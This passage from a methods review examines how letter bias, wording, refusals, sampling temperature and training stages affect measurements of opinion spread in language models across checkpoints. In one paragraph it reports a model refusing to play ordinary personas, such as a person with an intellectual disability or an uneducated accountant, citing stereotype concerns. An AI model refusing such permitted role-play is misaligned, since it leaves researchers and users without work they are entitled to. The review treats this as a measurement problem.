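| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 15% |

The models exaggerated the differences between profiles and lost most of the differences among people with the same profile. Asking the same question repeatedly didn't recover those lost differences. GPT-5-mini's variation across repeated answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile didn't explain.

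The models relied heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the persona valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation predictable from the profile, compared with 14% among people, for whom country mattered most. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found a similar effect in three US surveys, where party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in models' answers as in people's.

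For models like these, a fall in persona spread between two checkpoints could be an improvement. But the same models can also have too little spread on particular questions. When asked about their interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's chose "quite interested", compared with 33% of people. Only about one in a thousand personas reported no interest at all, although one in five people did.

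Matching the human split of variation between and within personas isn't enough either. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) had models rate the mood and attitudes of 300 simulated employees over six workdays. The split was close to published human norms for 26 of 34 models, but few models matched the shape of the human distributions or the correlations between different ratings.

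A small spread is hard to interpret without human answers for comparison. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral judgements. Politics may matter little in these dilemmas, in which case a small effect would be appropriate, but the study has no human answers to check this against. The prompt also told the model to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which could have suppressed differences between the personas.

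Even an explicit refusal to play a persona can come from either avoiding a stereotype or relying on one. HER-32B sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly because such a personality might not suit a stable career in accounting.

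Researchers can compare profiles that state a view with profiles that only hint at it, through details such as age or occupation, to tell whether a model can no longer express some views or is avoiding stereotypes. If a profile says that someone wants less immigration and the model still answers "more", it has failed to follow the persona, and avoiding stereotypes can't explain the failure. Dierking and colleagues found failures of this kind after one-sided training. If the answers change with stated views but not with age or occupation, the model is more likely to be avoiding stereotypes. Running both sets of profiles at every checkpoint would show whether the answers had come to vary less with stated views, with hints, or with both.

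## How far do wording, answer order and refusals change the measured spread?

A model's answers vary with prompt details unrelated to anyone's views, such as which option comes first or whether the question asks for a "view" or an "opinion". If these details affect two checkpoints differently, they can create an apparent narrowing or hide a real one.

### The bias towards option A

In their census study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how often models choose an option because of its letter. Their 43 models run from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are now of historical interest, but the method still applies. They kept the letters in alphabetical order and moved the answers around, so that "male" was option A in one prompt and option B in another. For most models they tried every possible order on questions with up to six answers, and as many as 5,000 orders on longer ones. A model that responds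 only to content will choose each letter equally often over all these orders. The bias is the deviation from that:

A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. A model that picks A 90% of the time on two-option questions has an A-bias of 0.40.

Every model had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models.

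Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour the label "A" because it often begins English sentences. When they relabelled option B as "I", which is even more common, small models preferred "I". Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, made the letter bias somewhat less common, but the models then favoured certain positions in the list more strongly. Changing the labels is therefore not enough, and it is safer to average over answer orders.

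A rating scale has only two natural orders, ascending and descending. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) uses both, for example listing the importance of religion from "very important" down and from "not at all important" up. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To correct for this, the paper reversed the scale in half of the samples and converted those answers back to the original scale.

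### How answer order can reverse a result

Suppose a base model chooses option A 90% of the time, whatever the text of that option. After a round of training, the model answers "more" to a question about immigration 80% of the time, wherever that answer appears in the list.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "more" when it is option A | 90% | 80% |
| Answers "more" when it is option B | 10% | 80% |
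| Entropy with a single order | 0.47 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Entropy after averaging over both orders | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Part of the entropy that comes from order | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

A researcher who used one answer order would report that the model's answers had become more varied, while one who averaged over both orders would report narrowing. The base model's answers depended only on the option's letter, so neither result shows that the model lost an opinion. The last row gives the difference between the two entropies, and reporting it for every checkpoint would reveal this dependence on the letter.

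In the census study, the smallest base models looked narrow before averaging, and entropy rose steadily with model size. With averaging, base models of every size gave nearly uniform answers, so the first fall in entropy from that level may only reflect better comprehension.

However, that study provides limited evidence that instruction tuning improved comprehension. Tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models above 70 billion parameters. Even GPT-4's answers, which matched the census best, were closer to it than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

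The same near-uniformity casts doubt on claims about which groups a model represents. In the OpinionQA polls, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that low-income and moderate respondents, whom base models had seemed to match best, gave the most uniform answers of any income or ideology group. Widowed people and those over 65, whom models had matched poorly, gave the least uniform answers of any marital-status or age group. A model that answered at random would therefore show the same pattern of matches.

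Better comprehension can't explain every fall in spread, though. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number, a task for which a flat distribution is correct. Ansari first calculated each model's "valid mass", the total probability that it gives a number in the requested range and then stops. The main analysis excluded models with a valid mass below 0.10, because their distribution over numbers would describe only a small part of their behaviour.

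In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that passed this check, the tuned model's answers were further from uniform. When Gemma 3 4B chose numbers from 1 to 30, 13.5% of the base version's probability would have had to move to make the distribution uniform, compared with 96.6% for the tuned version, which chose 17 almost every time. Here the base model could handle the format, and its flatter answers were better. But choosing a number isn't expressing a value, and the prompts differed, since the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw a chat format.

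### Paraphrases and forced choices

Changing a few words in a prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which has four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They put each proposition in ten wordings that differed only in the opening question. Mistral contradicted itself across the wordings on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

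The models ran at a temperature of zero, which in principle makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Repeating one wording would therefore have shown no spread, but across the ten wordings GPT-3.5 was divided on more than a third of the propositions. If a training round made a model less sensitive to wording, a study with ten wordings would record a narrowing that a study with one wording would miss.

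Forcing a choice has an even larger effect. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on one, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer. Even Mistral 7B v0.1, which gave valid answers most often of the ten models, failed to choose an option about a quarter of the time. Adding "you have to pick one of the four options" worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on GPT-4. Threats such as "or I will lose my job" made the Llama 2 models answer less often. So the same forcing prompt can yield a full set of answers from one checkpoint and almost none from the next.

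The researchers then asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. Mistral mostly agreed with 23 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and GPT-3.5 did the same on 19. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the format itself pushes answers in one direction. That direction varies between formats. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that turning questions into yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers, and that in English the models leaned towards "no".

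Rozado, in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), disputes the comparison with a spinning arrow because models' overall results leaned in a similar political direction across retakes and different tests, whereas random answers would have scored near the political centre. Röttger and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since both models they tested stayed in the libertarian left quadrant under all ten wordings. A model's overall lean can therefore be stable even when its answers to particular questions are not. However, studies of narrowing usually measure spread question by question, where answers are least stable.

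### Are current models more stable?

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested consumer chatbots, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each chatbot scored the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. When two different chatbots scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time.

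Vasilyev kept the list of actions in the same order for both runs on one day and changed the order the next day. For the Claude and Gemini models, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. For all the chatbots, runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to the new order. These effects are small, but Vasilyev reordered the actions rather than the answer options, so the study can't show how strong letter bias is.

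*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still have an extreme preference for "yes" or for "no". It also describes a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues of nine older models, in which training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes in a question that are known to bias people, but more sensitive to other changes.

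Training on survey data may reduce the effect of answer order. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), shuffling the options lowered a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's scores for matching human answers by only 0.02 to 0.08, from original scores between 0.78 and 0.89. Since training can increase or decrease prompt sensitivity, a correction estimated at one checkpoint may be wrong for the next, so a tracking study has to estimate it again at each checkpoint.

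### Option letters and written answers

Reading the probabilities of the option letters assumes that the model's answer begins with a letter. Base models given a question-and-answer format may well begin that way, but chat models often begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer on 414 opinion questions. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed up to 66% of the time. Larger models had fewer mismatches, and asking for a single letter usually reduced the mismatches but did not eliminate them.

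Scoring by option letter and scoring by written answer can also give very different entropies. Wang and colleagues asked each question with the options in ten different orders and calculated the entropy of the ten choices. With the least restrictive prompt, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.19 by letter and 0.41 by written answer. Written answers had lower entropy in five of the six models. The exception was Mixtral 8x7B, with 0.52 by letter and 0.68 by written answer.

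Some of Llama 2's consistency may have come from repeated refusals, because the model refused up to 51% of the questions. Even so, a researcher who used letter probabilities at one checkpoint and written answers at the next could measure a large fall in entropy even if the model had not changed. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends inspecting the written answers of instruction-tuned models, because these were less sensitive to changes in the prompt than letter probabilities were.

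Ansari's valid mass is a quick check for this problem. With its default chat format, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B almost always starts with a marker that opens its reasoning, so the probability of an immediate number is practically zero. Software can still rescale the numbers' tiny probabilities to sum to one, but the resulting distribution describes answers that the model almost never gives. A high valid mass shows that the model answers in the right form, but it doesn't show that the model understood the question.

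### Chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Yun, An and colleagues tested whether the template makes answers more alike in *The Price of Format* (2025). They gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks, both with the full template and as a bare instruction. In one test, they requested 1,024 random news headlines each way. The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other topics with the bare instruction, but were overwhelmingly about science with the template.

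Across the five models and nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, it doubled the average distance in meaning between completions of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. Yun and colleagues also tried templates with meaningless markers, and plain text with only the words "user" and "assistant", but both gave less variety than the bare instruction. None of the tasks measured values, so the size of the effect on opinions is unknown.

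Prompting both a base model and a later checkpoint in plain text keeps the chat template from affecting the comparison, but it could miss narrowing that appears only in the chat format that users get. Testing the later checkpoint in both formats shows whether the narrowing is limited to chat. If its answers are as varied as the base model's in plain text but much less varied with the template, training has narrowed the chat behaviour without removing the wider range.

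### Refusals and neutral answers

There are three common ways to handle a refusal: drop it, count it as an answer of its own, or enter it as an even split between the options, as Scherrer and colleagues did. The choice can decide the result. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether to admit more immigrants, before and after a training round:

| Answers before → after | Refusals dropped | Refusals as a separate answer | Refusals as an even split |
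|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for, 50 against → 10 for, 10 against, 80 refusals | 1 → 1 bit | 1 → 0.92 bits | 1 → 1 bit |
| 100 for → 50 for, 50 refusals | 0 → 0 bits | 0 → 1 bit | 0 → 0.81 bits |
| 50 for, 50 against → 50 for, 50 refusals | 1 → 0 bits | 1 → 1 bit | 1 → 0.81 bits |

In the second row, the model starts to refuse without expressing any new view, and two of the three methods show a large rise in spread. In the last row, the model stops giving one side of the argument, but the measured spread doesn't change if refusals are counted as a separate answer. Dropping refusals gives the right entropy for the views that remain, but in the first row it hides that the model now expresses a view only a fifth of the time.

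It is better to report the response rate and the entropy of the remaining answers as separate results. The entropy with refusals counted as an answer is made up of exactly these parts:

entropy with refusals = entropy of answering or refusing + response rate × entropy of the answers

In the first row, this is 0.72 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92 bits after training.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the 1,506 questions in their copy of OpinionQA. The response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, or from about 1,470 questions to about 330. Dropping the refusals and comparing average entropies would leave most of the questions in the first average out of the second. If GPT-4 had mainly refused divisive questions, its average entropy could have fallen even if its answers to the remaining questions were as varied as before.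 Comparing only questions that both versions answered avoids this error, but the result then applies only to those questions.

GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. Asking the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so random variation can't account for most of the difference. The model's opinions could have shifted without narrowing. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns that such changes between versions can happen without announcement, and that studies using models as survey respondents usually report only one version of each model.

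A model can decline to pick an answer option without refusing to discuss the question. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 responses in which a model hadn't picked one of the four options. In 95% of them, the model said it couldn't express an opinion. But 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% were outright refusals. Counting all of these as refusals would discard many answers that expressed a view or set out several, so a study should at least count one-sided answers, two-sided answers and refusals separately.

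The neutrality of a model's answers can also change between releases. In Vasilyev's study, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor, Opus 5.5, came out. A researcher who tested it only on those days might have mistaken a temporary change in the service for a lasting effect of training. Vasilyev also cites Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found more hedging over time.

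### Splitting the variance

To find out how much of a measured change comes from training, a researcher can test every checkpoint with the same questions, each in several wordings and several answer orders. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out a statistical model for data of this kind. Adapted to checkpoints, it treats each measured score, such as the entropy of the answers to one prompt, as a sum:

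score = overall average + question + wording + order + checkpoint + interactions + noise

The question term is high for questions on which the model's answers are split at every checkpoint. The checkpoint term is the overall change that a tracking study is meant to measure. An interaction is an effect that depends on two things at once, as when a wording lowers entropy at one checkpoint but not at the other.

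If both checkpoints receive exactly the same prompts, the separate effects of question, wording and order cancel out of the comparison, but their interactions with the checkpoint do not. With n questions, w wordings and o orders, the uncertainty in the measured change is approximately

variance of the change = 2 × (Q/n + W/w + O/o + E/(n × w × o))

Q, W and O are the variances of the interactions of question, wording and order with the checkpoint, and E is the variance of the remaining noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect as about 1.96 times the square root of such a variance. Suppose that Q is 0.09, W and O are 0.01 each, and E is 0.04, all in squared bits:

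| Questions | Wordings | Orders | Prompts per checkpoint | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.40 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.39 bits |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.22 bits |

Going from 100 questions to 1,000 hardly reduces the smallest detectable change, because every question still has the same wording and answer order. Using the same 1,000 prompts to ask fewer questions in more forms nearly halves it. If a question has few options, testing every order removes the order term. Letter bias can still make the entropy for each prompt look low, so the study also has to measure entropy after averaging over orders.

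The real variances have to be estimated in a pilot study, and they differ greatly between tasks. On a general knowledge test, Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, compared with about 80% for differences between questions. In ratings of whether answers were safe, the choice of judge model mattered most. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that wording matters more for opinions, so a pilot on factual questions would be a poor guide. The pilot should also run each prompt more than once, because *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that a study with single runs can't separate random noise from the most complex interactions.

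Messing's method averages only over prompts that measure the same thing. Two paraphrases of a question about immigration usually do, as do two versions with the answer options in a different order. A forced-choice prompt and a free-text prompt may not, and averaging their results could hide that a model still argues both sides in an essay but always picks the same option in a survey.

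## Can sampling temperature explain an apparent narrowing?

Two checkpoints can receive exactly the same prompts and still differ in measured spread because of how the software draws their tokens. The main setting is the sampling temperature, T, which rescales the model's probabilities before each draw:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Here p is the token's original probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Raising T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together.

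### The same entropy from two different causes

At T = 1, the example model answers "more" 50% of the time, "about as many" 30% and "fewer" 20%. At T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the software squares these probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their total, 0.38. The model then gives the three answers 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5% of the time, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits. The result matches the earlier example of sharpening, which also squared the probabilities. A researcher who sampled the old checkpoint at T = 1 and the new one at T = 0.5 would therefore find this narrowing even if training had changed nothing.

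Suppose instead that a training round moves the answers to 23.7% "more", 65.8% "about as many" and 10.5% "fewer". The entropy is again 1.23 bits, but a different answer is now the most common. Changing the temperature can't produce this result, because raising every probability to the same power never changes their order. The same fall in entropy can therefore come from sharpening or from a narrowing combined with a shift in opinion.

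Temperature can still change the average answer. If the three answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces the mean from 1.70 to 1.45. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that temperature changes both a model's expected survey answer and the spread of its answers. In that paper, lowering the temperature made predictions of human answers worse with every prompting method.

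In free text, temperature can even change which opinion is most common, because it acts on tokens and not on opinions. Suppose that at T = 1 a model starts its answer with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30% and "Never" 30%, so it opposes the policy in 60% of its answers. At T = 0.25, "Yes" rises to 61% and the model mostly supports the policy, because "Yes" is the most likely single token while opposition is split between two. So if a researcher samples two checkpoints at different temperatures, a change in the most common opinion may come from the temperature difference.

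### Top-p truncation

Researchers often combine temperature with top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling. At each step the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.95, a token that has 95% of the probability becomes the only one the model can produce.

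The same value of p can therefore affect a base model and a tuned model differently. Suppose p is 0.95. If the base model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, all three can still be sampled. If the tuned model gives them 96%, 3% and 1%, only the first can be, and the measured entropy is 0 instead of 0.27 bits. In the self-training experiment by Sumit and colleagues, a top-p of 0.95 left only one possible token at 73% of steps in the starting model and at 90% after five rounds.

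Truncation also narrows the output of base models. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared short continuations written by base models with the real continuations in their training text. For the open model OLMo, the effective number of different continuations was 339 in the training text, 297 with full sampling, 287 with top-p and 219 with greedy decoding. The model's output was less varied than its training text under every setting, but greedy decoding made the gap look almost three times as large as full sampling did.

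### Which setting should a comparison use?

Suppose the base model answers 50/30/20 and the later checkpoint answers 90/6/4. These are the entropies that a researcher would measure with unlimited samples, if the software applies temperature first and top-p second:

| Setting | Base model | Later checkpoint | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities, or T = 1 without top-p | 1.49 bits | 0.57 bits | 62% |
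| T = 0.6 for both | 1.33 bits | 0.13 bits | 90% |
| T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for both | 1.33 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| T = 1 for the base model, T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for the later one | 1.49 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| T = 2 for both | 1.56 bits | 1.22 bits | 22% |

Using the same setting for every checkpoint prevents the most basic error, but the size of the fall still depends on the setting chosen. Karouzos and colleagues used T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 throughout their Olmo 3 study, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. In the example, this setting makes a 62% fall look like a complete loss. It may affect long free-text answers differently.

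Sampling each model at its developer's recommended temperature measures what users are likely to get, but it mixes the effect of training with the developer's choice of temperature. The default temperatures for the base models behind Murthy and colleagues' 2024 comparison were 1.0 for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma.

A third option is to test every checkpoint at a range of temperatures. If the later model is less varied at all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of temperature. Testing a range can also reveal abilities that don't show at a single temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared how well Qwen3-4B and a version trained further with reinforcement learning solved reasoning problems. Drawing more answers at one temperature never let the original model catch up, but combining answers from temperatures between 0 and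 1.4 let it solve about as many problems as the trained version.

For closed questions, it is best to read the exact probabilities. This avoids truncation and sampling noise, and the researcher can later calculate the result for any other temperature. Free text has too many possible answers for this, so the nearest equivalent is to sample at T = 1 with top-p switched off. Researchers who are also interested in users' experience can add a second measurement at the recommended settings.

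### Entropy matching

Even exact probabilities don't show whether training merely sharpened a model or also changed its opinions. Entropy matching tests this in three steps:

1. Calculate the earlier model's mean entropy over all the questions.
2. Find the temperature at which the later model has the same mean entropy. Entropy never falls as temperature rises, so a simple search finds it.
3. Compare the two models' answer distributions on each question at that temperature.

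Both narrowed distributions above need a temperature of 2, which reverses the squaring by taking the square root of each probability. The last two columns give the share of answers that would have to change to match the original 50/30/20 split.

| Later model | After matching | Difference before matching | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 16% | 0% |
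| 23.7 / 65.8 / 10.5 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 36% | 20% |

No answers would still have to change in the sharpened model, but 20% would in the other, and temperature can't explain that 20%.

Sumit and colleagues matched entropies in this way on factual questions to correct a self-trained model's overconfidence. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) used the method to compare ways of fine-tuning models on mathematics and code. Temperatures of about 0.93 and 0.91 lowered two models' mean entropies from 0.906 and 0.938 to 0.802, the mean entropy of a third model. The models then generated their answers at a further temperature of 0.6 or 0.8, where their entropies may no longer have been equal. A study of opinions should therefore match entropies at the temperature it uses for the comparison.

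Using one temperature for all questions can remove only a uniform sharpening. Suppose the earlier model's answers split 50/30/20 on each of two questions, and training changes the first split to 90/6/4 but not the second. Matching the earlier model's mean entropy requires sampling the later model at a temperature of about 2.85. The leading answer then gets 58% on the first question and 39% on the second, compared with the original 50% on both. The test shows a difference on both questions, although training changed only one and the ranking of the answers stayed the same.

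Choosing a separate temperature for each question to equalize entropy removes this unevenness. Any remaining difference between the distributions comes from how the answers rank by probability or from the shape of the distribution. With only two options, distributions with equal entropy must be either identical or mirror images.

When Jo compared a small model's answers with the American public's, choosing the best temperature for each question removed about half the distance between them. That half came from the model's answers being too concentrated or too spread out. Temperature could not correct most of the rest, for example because the model ranked the answers in the wrong order. Jo chose the temperatures to minimise the distance itself, which is more generous to the temperature explanation than matching entropy.

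The narrowing is real even if rescaling the temperature produces a perfect match. If the exact probabilities at T = 1 moved from 50/30/20 to 65.8/23.7/10.5, training changed the model, and anyone who uses it at the same temperature as before gets less varied answers. The match shows only that changing the temperature could reverse the change on these questions.

### Can a higher temperature bring lost variety back?

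A change may be harder to reverse in a real model than in a list of three options, because the model may have almost no probability left on the other answers. Odds of 999 to 1 in favour of one answer at T = 1 fall only to about 32 to 1 at T = 2. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model at T = 1 gave the highest possible rating in every trial that used the word "only", while people's ratings varied.

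*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found similar stability in simulated survey respondents. GPT, Gemini and Grok models produced nearly the same averages and spreads at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The same respondents tended to score high or low each time, so most of the spread came from differences between their profiles and little from random draws.

Other studies found larger effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat a classic experiment on ordering stock. Their choices became more varied and closer to people's as the temperature rose, though the comparison included only valid answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that low temperatures made the answers to several survey questions collapse onto one option. Higher temperatures largely prevented this but produced many more invalid answers.

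Incoherence is a much bigger problem in long answers than in single-letter answers. Suppose that at each step ten sensible tokens equally share 99.9% of the probability, and 100,000 senseless ones equally share the remaining 0.1%. At T = 1, about 82% of 200-token answers contain no senseless token. At T = 1.2, the senseless tokens' share rises to 1.4% per step, and only about 5% of answers contain none. At T = 1.5, more than one token in six is senseless. Each senseless token is very unlikely, but there are so many that flattening the distribution moves a lot of probability to them.

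Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analysed this problem mathematically and tested it on programming, arithmetic and story writing. They distinguished precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. Entropy rises with temperature whether or not the extra variety is plausible, but recall rises only if the model reaches more of the plausible outputs. As temperature rose, recall in arithmetic increased at first and then dropped to zero. In programming and story writing, it improved little or not at all before it fell.

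Changing the training worked better. On stories by the small model Olmo-1B, training with a loss function designed for coverage raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 and barely changed precision (81.4 and 81.3).

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a later study of programming, supports part of this result. It tested twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. The share of problems with at least one correct program in 100 attempts rose until T = 2.6, where it reached 91%, and dropped steeply near 3.0. A high temperature therefore helped the model find correct programs, but those programs were still built alike. Their structural diversity was 0.175, compared with 0.264 for a model trained to avoid repeating itself, and none of the twelve temperatures closed this gap.

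Extra randomness also doesn't recreate the way people differ from each other. In all three models tested in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default moved the correlations between simulated people's answers to different questionnaires further from the human ones. Murthy and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 as well as the defaults. Higher temperatures raised their colour score, but by less than changing the prompt did, and slightly lowered the estimated probability that a simulated group held more than one concept of an animal or politician. They discarded some high-temperature runs because too many answers were invalid.

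Some papers draw a stronger conclusion than this evidence allows. Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues to claim that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training, but the cited work included no questions about opinions. *The Alignment Tax* concludes that no change in decoding can undo the loss, based on ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 28.5% of questions at T = 1, 30% at T = 0.7 and 33.5% with a top-p of 0.9. But every alternative to T = 1 restricted the model further, and none used a higher temperature, which might have restored some of the variety.

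## At which stage of post-training does the spread fall?

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot can show that answers narrowed, but not which stage of post-training narrowed them. Two studies tested checkpoints from each stage. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances on contested questions, and Karouzos and colleagues tracked how varied a model's answers are across many kinds of task. Both studies suggest that, with ordinary training data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most important stage for value questions.

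### Tracking stances during training

Bhatia and colleagues post-trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion). They drew their test questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They rephrased the prompts as questions, filtered out the factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At every checkpoint, each model answered each of the 550 questions five times at a temperature of 0.7.

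GPT-4o then labelled the stance of each answer as a set of probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Averaging the probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives the model's mean stance, for example 40% support, 50% neutral and 10% oppose. Two measures describe how it changes:

drift magnitude = mean probability of a stance at the end of a stage − mean probability at the start

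drift time = training steps until the stance is close to its highest or lowest level / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the peak. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 60% and gets close to its peak after 200 of 2,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.30 and the drift time is 0.1. Drift time means little when a stance hardly moves, because the peak is mostly noise.

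### Fine-tuning data sets the stance

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. The two datasets differed in a similar way on the other topics.

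The models had picked up the stances of their training data. In WildChat, 72% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% of them were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. The base models and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the data, although WildChat also has over five times as many examples.

In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% contained refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. A model trained on them may therefore learn to decline more often than to present several views. The researchers didn't sort the trained models' own neutral answers into these two categories, so it isn't clear how much this happened.

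### Preference data with and without a gap in values

The next stage was preference optimisation with PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO compares answers by their average log-probability per token and doesn't use a reference model. The researchers trained on the widely used preference datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that this training caused little or no drift.

Their results for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO, 0.01 with DPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The PPO and SimPO increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which the researchers count as an effect of SFT. A safer conclusion is that preference optimisation changed stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat did.

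Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data offered little to learn about values. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, they built pairs with a wide gap in values. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer that supported a given value and one that opposed it. They marked the supportive answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other.

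These are the changes in the preferred stance, averaged over the 11 topics, for two models that had first been fine-tuned on WildChat:

| | Llama 3 3B, trained to support | Llama 3 3B, trained to oppose | Qwen3 4B, trained to support | Qwen3 4B, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

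DPO can change a model's stances when the training data favours a particular stance. The researchers add that it amplifies stances the model already tends to take but moves the model only partway towards others. The Qwen averages fit this, but the Llama averages don't. When Llama was trained to oppose, opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, including a rise of 0.90 on abortion. A rise of more than 0.5 is enough to make opposition the most common stance.

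The researchers attribute the differences between the three methods to their training objectives. PPO penalises distance from the fine-tuned model, and SimPO stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. However, they used the recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. The table therefore can't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from the method itself.

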